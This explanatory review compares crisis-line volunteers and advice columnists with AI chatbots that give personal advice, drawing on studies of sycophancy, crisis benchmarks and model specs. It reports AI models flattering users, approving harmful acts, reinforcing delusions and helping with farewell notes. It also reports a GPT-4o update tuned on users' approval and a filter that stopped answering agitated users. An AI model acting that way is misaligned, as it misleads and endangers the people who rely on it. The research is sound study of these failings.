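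Short-term outcomes make it especially hard to tell whether workers should challenge callers. A woman who has quarrelled with her brother might end a call upset because the worker asked whether he had known she would tell their parents, and then write him the letter that ends the quarrel. If the worker had instead agreed that he owed her an apology, she might have ended the call feeling much better and gone on waiting for one. A rating of her mood at the end of the call would favour the second response. Nobody knows how often this happens, because researchers rarely ask what callers did about their relatives, jobs or plans in the following months.

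### Few studies count the challenges

Researchers have mostly sorted what helpers do into listening and directing, or into looking back and moving forward. Neither division separates accepting what a caller says from questioning it. A helper who says "Ring your sister tonight" is being directive but may accept everything the caller believes. Asking "What do you think she would say about it?" sounds much less directive, yet it challenges the caller's account. Cox and colleagues coded closed questions as problem-solving, so "Did he know you were going to tell them?" would go in the same group as "Is he older than you?"

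The confrontation trials measured blunt criticism in treatment for alcohol and drug problems, where people usually met their counsellor more than once. The nearest evidence from crisis lines is the 2013 training trial, with its questions about reasons for living, but it concerns suicide, which almost every helper wants to prevent. It can't be applied to a caller who is determined to leave her husband or cut off her parents, because the helper can't be as sure what she should do.

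There is a little more evidence about when to challenge someone. Cox and colleagues cite laboratory research on how people respond when others tell them about unpleasant events. Effective listeners first comforted and validated a very distressed person, then challenged them or suggested another way of seeing things once the distress had eased. That agrees with Gerard Egan's advice to understand people before challenging them.

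## Whether people are helped by the answers they prefer

Nearly all the callers Gould's team interviewed said the call had helped them, columnists get letters of thanks, and AI companies count how often users give an answer a thumbs-up. Anyone who relies on such approval assumes that people can tell a useful answer from a merely pleasant one. Some experiments have tested this assumption by separately measuring what people thought of a reply and how it affected them.

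### Sympathy and another way of looking at it

Most people believe that talking about something upsetting makes it hurt less. Nils and Rimé tested this belief in *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (2012) with 89 people in Belgium, most of them about 20 years old. Each watched a short, distressing film that included scenes from Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a close friend, partner or sibling who had not seen it.

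The researchers had told the listeners how to respond. Some showed sympathy. Others reframed the film by offering another way to see it. They said, for example, that the footage had led to tougher laws and closed a cruel livestock market, and that people also invent vaccines and help the homeless. Some listeners did both, and the rest stayed neutral.

Two days later, 81 of the participants watched the film again. Those whose listener had reframed it rated their upset at 5.7 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for the others. Straight after the conversation, people who received sympathy had been more upset than those who did not, although it had made them feel closer to the listener and less lonely. None of these effects of sympathy remained two days later.

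Participants then rated how much the conversation had helped them. Those who had received sympathy gave slightly higher ratings, though the difference could be due to chance. Those whose listener had used reframing recovered best, but reframing made no significant difference to the ratings.

A helper can offer both sympathy and reframing. Listeners who did both helped participants recover and feel closer to them. A counsellor can likewise accept that the sister is hurt and then ask how her brother might see things. But the reframing in this experiment was itself consoling, and nobody told the participants that they had behaved badly or misread their own lives. The result supports offering a distressed person another view of events, but gives little support to criticising them.

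Strangers may be able to help in the same way. Nils and Rimé describe a 2004 experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues in which people discussed an upsetting film with someone working for the researchers. People whose listener questioned their view of the film recovered better than people who did not talk at all, but those whose listener supported their view did no better than the people who did not talk.

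### Helpful replies that people don't rate higher

*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) came closer to the conditions of an advice column because people wrote about their own troubles. Its 115 participants, mostly students, spent 15 minutes writing about a stressful event. Some then read a short message they believed another participant had sent. In one version, the sender said they had been through something similar and understood how it must have felt. In the other, the sender said learning from such experiences would help the participant deal with the next one.

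Among participants who had just written about their deepest feelings, negative emotion averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale after the message about learning, 2.4 after the sympathetic message and 2.2 after no message. Yet participants found the two messages equally pleasant and supportive, and their ratings of the messages were unrelated to how they felt. The message about learning also contained praise ("I admire the way you dealt with this situation"), which may explain part of its benefit. The researchers tried only one message of each kind.

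Other research is less favourable to reframing. *Inter-brain coupling tracks emotional co-regulation*, a small study from 2026, found that reframing had only a limited effect on mood after short conversations. In *More Validation, Less Reappraisal*, people reported after everyday conversations how well they had influenced the other person's feelings. They thought validation and soothing worked best, and that reframing and problem-solving worked inconsistently. But they were judging their own help, and immediate comfort is easier to notice than recovery two days later.

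*How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment comparing two styles of AI reply. In it, 380 adults in Guangzhou, China, recalled a recent disappointment or worry and had a short chat about it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The AI acknowledged the feeling in every chat. It invited half the participants to consider another interpretation and helped them choose something to do. It repeatedly reassured the rest and encouraged them to come back for comfort.

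Both styles reduced distress by about the same amount, and participants rated them equally helpful. Everyone then read about a new setback and dealt with it without the AI. Negative feelings fell by 0.99 points on a seven-point scale among people who had received the first style, and by 0.71 among those who had received reassurance. The reassured group also felt more strongly that they would need the AI again, which isn't surprising because the AI had invited them back. The difference in coping was modest and appeared within minutes of the chat, so it may not last, but users' ratings of the AI would not have shown it.

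### When readers compare AI with columnists

Some of the best-known comparisons between AI and human advisers rely on ratings alone. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe and colleagues, 2023) compared answers to 50 questions from ten advice columns. Each of 404 people saw one question with two answers, one by the columnist and one by ChatGPT. Participants rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful. They couldn't reliably tell which answer a human had written, though most said they would rather have a human answer their own questions. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long as the columnists', but readers still preferred them in a second survey with answers of similar length.

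*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

Much better models have since replaced both of these, but a comparison made today would have the same problem. The raters were judging answers to other people's questions, so they didn't have to act on the advice, and nobody asked the letter-writers what happened to them. Their ratings measure how wise and considerate an answer seems to an outsider who has heard one side of the story. If a columnist tells the sister that she owes her brother an apology, such readers may well find the answer unkind, and their low rating wouldn't show whether the columnist was right or needlessly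 harsh.

### Eleven AI models and the forum's verdicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science, measured how often AI models take the user's side and what this does to people. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice
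- 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole on which the forum's verdict was YTA ("you're the asshole")
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about when one sent some documents or copying a former supervisor's signature onto one's work.

The researchers then used an AI model to sort the replies by whether they approved of what the user had done or planned to do. They had checked the model's judgments against people's.

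The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," and called it unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

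Cheng and colleagues report that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which evidently means 49 percentage points. On the advice requests, humans approved 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. A 49% relative increase would have brought the models to only 58%. On the forum posts, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases where the forum had found fault, and they approved of 47% of the harmful acts. The three gaps average 49 points.

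The percentages for the advice requests and harmful acts leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. A typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful acts. So it openly approved of roughly one harmful act in ten and gave no clear verdict on most of them, which is still a bad result but much less alarming than 47%.

The comparison also depends on which humans were chosen. The human answers to the advice requests came from professional columnists, many of whom believe in giving verdicts, and from popular replies on Reddit, according to an earlier version of the paper under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers say they are not presenting these answers as ideal behaviour.

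The forum gives researchers verdicts on thousands of quarrels that no court or expert has judged. But the researchers used only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, so they counted every disagreement with the forum as sycophancy, even where the forum was wrong. They got similar results with paid online raters instead, and the forum is unlikely to have misjudged half of the posts. Still, both the forum and the raters had heard only the poster's side.

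### What approval does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI that took one of these positions throughout eight rounds of chat.

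The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an approving reply than after a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants reported | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
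| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred and trusted the approving reply, which made them less willing to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. People trusted the reply more when they believed a human had written it, but neither this belief nor a warm tone changed how much the reply influenced their view of the quarrel. Participants often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, people who thought their adviser was objective were swayed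 more.

The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This may be how they discouraged people from making amends, although the experiments did not test it directly.

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, which matter most here. Nobody knew who was at fault in those quarrels, so the disapproving AI must sometimes have blamed people who had done little wrong. Someone who has been badly treated may be better off if a supportive chat leads them to stop apologising. The researchers measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they actually apologised.

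The experiments compared approval only with disapproval. Suppose the sister asked both versions of the AI about her brother. One might tell her, "You did what a caring sister would do, and he owes you an apology," and the other, "You were wrong to go to your parents." Her letter doesn't establish either claim. A more careful adviser might answer, "Four months is a long silence. Did he know you were going to tell them?" The researchers did not test replies like this. They left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval. This supports the worry that a caller may take a listening volunteer's calm as agreement with a bad plan.

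### When AI advice reduced disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that economists often study. The decisions included how to invest money, how much to share with another person and how far to change an estimate given new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without AI, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

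The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had not used AI. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. These effects are small, but when the researchers asked 249 academics to predict the result, 82% thought AI would push people further apart. Even the more sycophantic chatbot brought people closer together, though less than the ordinary one did.

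Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and objections the chatbot mentions. If it offers eight arguments for a plan and five against, the five may include one the user had not considered. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, which fits this explanation.

The tasks probably account for much of the difference from Cheng's results. An investor wants the right answer and has little pride at stake, and the researchers had described the whole problem. In a quarrel, the AI hears only one side, and admitting a mistake is painful. Agreement also isn't always an improvement, because two people can choose to share different amounts with someone else without either being wrong.

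Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. Cheng's team compared an approving reply with a disapproving one, so their experiments can't show whether the sister would be worse off after a flattering chat than after thinking about the quarrel alone. Neither paper includes both real quarrels and a group that used no AI.

The two studies also seem to conflict on what people like. Cheng's participants preferred approval, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings can be true if people prefer agreement to criticism but grow suspicious when there is too much of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time.

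### An AI that knows its user

These experiments used single conversations with an AI that knew nothing else about the person. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's history with its user affects its answers. For two weeks, 38 American students asked the researchers' chatbot everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then had five models answer personal dilemmas with and without information from those conversations.

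Most of the five models sided with the user more when they had information about the user. A short profile, like those that chatbots with memory keep, raised sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after an invented conversation that contained nothing about a real user. The newest model, GPT 5.1, showed no significant change, so the problem isn't inevitable.

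Knowing more about the user could help an AI notice when a story changes, as it helps a peer counsellor, but it made most of these models less likely to find fault with the user. The sample was small, and the students had mostly not been seeking help with a quarrel, so the study can't show how a long series of conversations about a quarrel would go.

### Training on approval, and training against it

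Users' approval misled OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users so much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which had probably weakened other parts of the training that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in small trials appeared to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to those users' approval.

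Users soon complained, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people don't want ever more flattery. But they complained about flattery they could recognise, and a single agreeable answer about a brother may seem sensible to the person who asked.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research in which labelling a model as sycophantic changed what users thought of it, but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt or whether they would make amends. So Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues tried to change the model instead. They argue that models side with users partly because training gives too little weight to other people affected by the advice.

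In this method, the model reads about a conflict and lists the other people involved. It writes several possible answers, some from those people's points of view. A fixed copy of the model then judges whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto each answer. The model learns to prefer answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes. In one example, a busy researcher asks whether AI could write their reviews of conference papers. An answer about the importance of self-care might satisfy the researcher, but not the people who wrote the papers.

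The team tested the method on small open models, using datasets like those in the Science paper. On forum posts where the verdict was YTA, the model endorsed the poster in 75% of cases before training and 34% after. For another test, the researchers had the same quarrel told once from each side. The model cleared both tellers in 63% of these pairs before training and 27% after. On general advice, the aim was to approve as often as humans do, so a model that had only learned to find fault would have done badly. The gap between models and humans on this test shrank from 17.8 to 8 percentage points. After training, some models began to answer as if they were the injured party and described their own hurt feelings, a side effect the team had to correct.

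Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that personal advice has no correct answer to check a reply against. The forum's verdict is only a substitute, and their labels come from the single top-rated comment on each post. Clearing both sides of a quarrel can also be right, because sometimes nobody is to blame, and the forum has a verdict, NAH, for those cases.

The method also can't supply facts the user left out. If the sister asked such a model for advice, it would have to infer her brother's view from her letter, which doesn't mention whether he had asked her to keep his debts secret. Its answer might be unfair to him even if it were acceptable from the view it inferred.

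## Which of the helpers' rules an AI advisor can follow

Carolyn Hax tries to imagine what everyone in a letter would be thinking, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained AI models to do something similar. Other habits of human helpers may suit an AI advisor too. The five positions suggest seven rules:

1. Ask before judging.
2. Speak for the absent party.
3. Acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the plan.
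4. Ask permission before correcting.
5. Ask directly about suicide, and refer the person to help.
6. Neither argue with a delusion nor confirm it.
7. Leave the decision to the person.

Researchers have tested some of these rules on AI much more than others. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most tests of AI in this field have focused on emergencies. There is therefore a good deal of evidence on suicide and delusions, while evidence on family quarrels comes mainly from research on sycophancy.

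### Asking questions and speaking for the absent party

To ask before judging, a model has to recognize when its answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, ask about it and wait for the reply. This is easier in a chat than in an advice column. But given only the poster's account, the models that Cheng's team tested said that about half of the posters whom r/AmItheAsshole had blamed were not at fault.

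Speaking for the absent party is harder, because the model has to suggest how someone else might see things without making up facts about them. If it says "Your brother was ashamed," it is guessing, but it can ask "Might he have wanted to tell them himself?" and let the sister say what she knows. Training like that of Hatgis-Kessell's team can help with this. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is also relevant to absent parties. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the spec, models should attend to the circumstances of the people their work affects.

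A model that remembers its user still lacks the brother's account, and Jain and colleagues found that information about the user made most models take the user's side more. In a very long chat, the model may also lose a detail that would have helped the brother. A since-replaced version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warned that ChatGPT may cut part of a long conversation without the user knowing. If the sister mentioned early on that her brother had asked for more time, the model could later advise her as if he hadn't.

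### Accepting the feeling but not the plan

A helpline volunteer can approve of a caller's bad plan but can't carry it out, while a chatbot can often do both. If the sister types "Write him a message saying he has to apologise," a model that returns a polished message has backed her plan even without praising it.

Something similar happens in much more serious conversations. In August 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models. The newest models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. Many of the remaining worrying replies came when the model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, a few models still helped users write farewell notes to their families.

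*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test by Scale AI, measures warmth separately from other parts of a good reply. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and set criteria for a good reply to each one. A panel of three AI models judged whether replies from 25 models met each criterion, and agreed well with clinicians on a sample. The table shows how many criteria the models met, weighted by importance. The best model varies by row.

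| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to practical help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer scores matter least, because the researchers' method of drafting criteria added one about disclaimers to every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it. The gap between compassion and de-escalation, which means calming a crisis without endorsing harm, matters more. Several models scored above 85% for compassion but below 50% for de-escalation. Rein and colleagues call this "warmth without intervention". At least in a crisis, these models follow the first half of the third rule well and the second half poorly.

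An AI advisor can easily ask permission before correcting someone, since this takes only one extra message in a chat. It might write, "I see a problem with asking for an apology first. Would you like to hear it?" The question is sincere only if the model accepts a no. When staying quiet would be dangerous, such as when a user plans to drive home drunk, the model should give the warning straight away without asking.

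An advisor may not always need permission to object in milder cases either, since the people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments seem to have learned from objections they hadn't asked for. But people may take an uninvited objection worse when it's about their marriage than when it's about an investment.

### Recognising a crisis and doing something about it

The 988 crisis line requires its counsellors to ask everyone about suicide. A general chatbot can't sensibly do that, because many of its users want help with an essay or a recipe. It has to recognise the signs first, then ask directly and tell the person where to get help.

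Rein and colleagues found that models are better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, in 35.3% of conversations it missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for getting the person help, such as naming a particular crisis service. The strongest model missed a step in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the weakest in 69.6%.

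Although a third of the conversations had a missing step, most of those still pointed the user to human help. The researchers examined 200 of them and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 5.5% offered none. In 77%, the model had named a crisis line or an emergency service. In 18%, the final reply contained no route to help, but usually an earlier one had. If that sample is typical, models recognised a crisis and then gave no way of reaching a person about 2% of the time. Most of the other failures were vague or incomplete guidance, which is a real but less serious fault.

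Counsellors trained at 988 or Samaritans would want a reply to ask directly about suicide, but DistressBench has no separate score for this. The clinicians agreed least about recognition, because they had not settled whether a reply must name the distress or only show that the model has understood it.

Lack of knowledge explains few of the failures. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that Claude was better than people who had just finished training in suicide intervention at judging replies to suicidal people. Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models its own reply next to one that met a criterion its reply had missed. For criteria worth 85% of the lost marks, the model could pick out the reply that met the criterion, but didn't rate it as the better message. Only 4% of the lost marks came from criteria that the model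 couldn't apply even after reading them.

Most models could follow the clinicians' rules more closely than they do, but tend to choose not to. That may sometimes be the right choice. The researchers scored only the last reply in each conversation, so a model could lose marks for not repeating advice it had given two messages earlier. A good volunteer wouldn't repeat a phone number in every message either. But the models also chose replies partly because they were longer, so their choices are a poor guide to what would help a person in crisis.

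Longer replies also scored better on the test. One model had the best score in five of the table's seven rows, and its typical reply was 747 words, more than twice as long as most models' replies. Someone in despair at one in the morning may not read that much. This kind of scoring also penalizes asking before judging, since a model that asks one short question and waits will meet few of the criteria.

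Mental health apps don't necessarily make help easier to find. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026) scored six AI apps, including Wysa and Replika, on how well they connected users in crisis to help. The apps averaged 24.9 points out of 65. In many of them, users could find the information only by talking to the chatbot, and several relied on outside websites with broken links. The scores may be biased, because Knysh and Pohrebniak designed the scale and were two of its three raters, and Pohrebniak works for Elomia Health, another company in the field, but a broken link to a crisis line is a fault however the apps are scored.

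### Delusions

When a user has a delusion, a model has to respond to the user's fear and stay honest about the belief. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) drew up standards from guidelines for therapists and tested models such as GPT-4o against them. One test message came from a user convinced he was dead. The models sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers attributed to sycophancy, and the larger and newer ones had the same problem. Licensed therapists responded appropriately to the same messages about 93% of the time, more often than any of the models.

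Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania, a state of extreme energy and overconfidence, in roughly 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, down from 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models still differ enough that a frightened person's safety may depend on which app they use.

Transluce designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult cases, so these percentages don't show how often real users encounter the problem. They also measure only half of the rule, because a model can avoid reinforcing a delusion by flatly contradicting it. If it does that to a man who thinks his neighbours are threatening him through the wall, he may close the chat and trust nobody.

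### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Whether an AI advisor can follow the rule about leaving the decision to the person depends heavily on what AI companies want from their models. In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values, including human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't mention.

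*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from the Spec that could have come from an advice column, about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point out what the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it must not treat its own prediction of what they would decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI also warns against models that aim only for the user's immediate approval.

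OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to the columnists' position than to the neutrality of a Samaritans volunteer. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and may take a side when asked. Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a user who wants only sympathy may be able to get it by asking.

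Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do little to prepare the model for hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, because waiting until morning usually does no harm. The sister's quarrel is harder, because another month of silence might let her brother calm down or convince him that she doesn't care, and a model can't predict which.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts it with OpenAI's rules because it emphasizes character and virtue. That approach might help with letters like the sister's, which no list of rules can anticipate, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell when the model has broken a rule.

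Models don't always behave as their companies instruct. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic has found sycophancy in Claude's advice on relationships. The DistressBench results suggest that models rarely lecture people. But a model's questions can still steer users without their noticing, as critics of motivational interviewing point out, so avoiding lectures isn't enough to leave users free to decide.

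### Long chats, second attempts and millions of users

When a helpline call ends, the caller has to do something else, but a chat with an AI model can go on all night and resume in the morning. Even a user who makes all their own decisions may end up discussing every one of them with the model.

Tests over longer conversations give mixed results. In DistressBench, models met 74.2% of the criteria in single exchanges and 68.5% in conversations with several. But nearly all the longer conversations had only three user messages, and they may just have been harder. Scale AI also had people hold 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and try to make it misbehave. The testers recorded at least one serious fault in 18 of the conversations, most often sycophancy. This shows that such faults can occur in long chats, but not how often they normally do,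 because the testers were trying to cause them.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested six leading models with 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. *K-Bench* (2026), published four months later, used conversations of up to 20 turns and found that models can do "remarkably well" when risk emerges gradually. The models may have improved in between, or the second test may have been more lenient. Both tests used short conversations compared with months of talking to the same chatbot about the same quarrel.

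In long chats, therefore, a model needs to do more than leave the decision to the person. It should notice when someone keeps coming back with the same story, as John did to the crisis chat service, and ask what they have tried since and who else they could talk to. Human helpers find this hard too, but the end of a shift limits how long a volunteer can keep talking to someone.

A user who dislikes an answer can also reword the question and try again. Writing to another columnist takes weeks, but starting a new chat takes seconds. A model that asks questions before judging can make this easier. Once it has asked the sister whether her brother wanted the debts kept secret, she knows which fact to leave out next time. She may do so without meaning to deceive, because she feels the model made too much of it. A model can partly protect against this by making its answer conditional, as the columnist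 did: "If he had asked you to keep it quiet, I'd start with an apology of your own." The sister then knows how that fact would change the advice, even if she leaves it out of her next message.

Finally, a model's habits affect far more people than any volunteer's. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support or other mental health help, as have almost half of users in severe distress. A brother and sister may both ask the same model about the same quarrel, and each may come away sure they are right.

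A single poorly targeted safety filter can also fail many people at once. Rein and colleagues found a model that gave no response in 34.2% of conversations where the situation was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those where the user was planning suicide. No helpline would train its volunteers to hang up on agitated callers. But a company that discovers a fault can correct it for everyone within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. A helpline can't change the habits of thousands of volunteers that fast.

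### The sister asks a chatbot

A model that followed the rules might answer the letter about the brother like this:

| What the model writes | Rule behind the sentence |
|---|---|
| "Four months without a word from your brother sounds painful, especially with your birthday in the middle of it." | Acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the plan |
| "Has anyone heard from him, and has he ever talked about wanting to die?" | Ask directly about suicide |
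| "If he has, or if nobody knows how he is, please get someone to check on him today, and a crisis line can help you work out what to say." | Refer the person to help |
| "Did he know you were going to tell your parents, or had he asked you not to?" | Ask before judging |
| "I've heard only your side, and he may feel that he should have had the chance to tell them himself." | Speak for the absent party |
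| "I have a doubt about asking for an apology first, if you'd like to hear it." | Ask permission before correcting |
| "What you do next is up to you, and I can help you write to him either way." | Leave the decision to the person |

The rule about delusions doesn't apply here, because nothing in the letter suggests one. The question about suicide concerns the brother, since his debts and silence are the worrying facts. If the sister had written that she couldn't go on like this, the model would have needed to ask about her too.

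The reply is not ideal. She asked how to get an apology and got several questions instead, and a person typing on a phone may answer only the last thing she read. In a chat, the model could ask about her brother's safety first and leave most of the rest for its next message. Mentioning a doubt is also a mild challenge, so asking permission is partly a courtesy.

The model's task is harder when she writes back. Suppose she says that a cousin saw him on Sunday and he's fine, that he had asked her to wait until the end of the month before telling anyone, and that she just wants a message asking him to apologise. The model now has good reason to question her plan. It could tell her that such a message may hurt him again, because she didn't give him the time he asked for, and suggest that she begin by apologising for that. If she still wants her own version, the model should write it, because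 the message is hers to send, but leave out insults and threats.

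## Which rules depend on a person who can be held to account

Suppose a chatbot tells the sister that she was wrong to go to her parents. She writes to them and her brother to say so, and the parents stop worrying about his debts and guarantee a loan he can't repay. If a columnist had given her that advice, she could complain to the newspaper. If a counsellor had, she could go back and ask why, and a professional body might discipline the counsellor. It is less clear who she should complain to about a chatbot, or what good it would do.

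Helpers are accountable if other people can ask them to explain themselves, correct them, punish them or make them repair a harm. Someone who says that advice should come from an accountable person may have any of five things in mind:

- The helper has a name and a reputation to lose.
- The helper can explain the advice and make amends if it was wrong.
- Somebody supervises the helper and can dismiss them.
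- The helper has a duty to act in an emergency, and the means to do so.
- The helper has standing to criticise this person, because of their relationship or a shared experience.

Few helpers have all five. Carolyn Hax's name is famous, but she can't send an ambulance. A 988 counsellor can send an ambulance and has a supervisor, but the caller may never learn the counsellor's surname.

### Reputation and amends

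Verdicts depend heavily on reputation. Columnists such as Dan Savage and Ellie Tesher can lose theirs, but the nearest thing a chatbot has is its maker's brand. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains why it is hard to punish an AI agent itself. Punishment and disgrace stay with people because they can't easily shed their identity, but an AI agent could copy itself and start again with new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes set up another to escape its debts.

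A large company can't change its name so easily, and complaints from users made OpenAI withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o. But a company's reputation does little to protect the sister from a bad answer that pleases her. Other readers of an advice column may spot a mistake that the letter writer missed, but only the sister sees what a chatbot tells her about her brother.

Helpers who challenge people after hearing one side of a story will sometimes be wrong, so they need to be able to explain themselves and put things right. If the sister asks a chatbot why it blamed her, it will readily give reasons, but these may not be what led to its first answer. If she tells it that it was mistaken, it will apologise, but it loses nothing by doing so and may make the same mistake in her next chat. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance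 to cover any damage they cause, which could compensate someone for a bad loan but couldn't repair a family quarrel.

### Trusting a person and relying on a machine

Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his habits, not his goodwill. Many later philosophers have held that only trust can be betrayed. *Trusting social robots* quotes one of them, Richard Holton, as saying that we feel betrayed when a person we trust lets us down but only disappointed when a machine does. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* concludes that people who say they trust an AI tool are really trusting those who design or use it.

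The distinction affects why someone listens to a challenge. When a counsellor tells the sister she may be making a mistake, she listens partly because she believes he wishes her well. With a chatbot, she can only go by how often it is right, and nobody tracks that for advice on family quarrels. *Why we believe chatbots* (2026) defines trust in a chatbot as willingness to act on its answers without checking them, which is much closer to what Baier called reliance.

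*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warning labels don't reduce a flattering AI's influence. An AI advisor would do better to give reasons the user can check, such as a detail from her own letter, than to expect her to trust it.

### Who has the right to criticise the sister

Whether a peer may criticise someone bluntly depends largely on the peer's standing. *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (Todd, 2019) lists four conditions that philosophers have proposed for standing to blame someone who has done wrong. The critic must not be a hypocrite, must not have been involved in the wrongdoing, must have good evidence, and must have some business in the matter. In Todd's example, Ian keeps interrupting his partner. Ian may be entitled to tell a friend who criticises him to mind his own business. If the friend treats his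 own partner the same way, Ian can add, "who are you to blame me?" Todd thinks that the second reply concerns standing in the strict sense, and that people lose such standing only by lacking commitment to the values they appeal to.

A chatbot meets some of these conditions easily. The sister makes the quarrel the chatbot's business by asking about it, and the chatbot has never given away a brother's secret. Its evidence is poor, but so is the evidence of every helper who hears only one side. It is harder to say whether a chatbot can be committed to any values.

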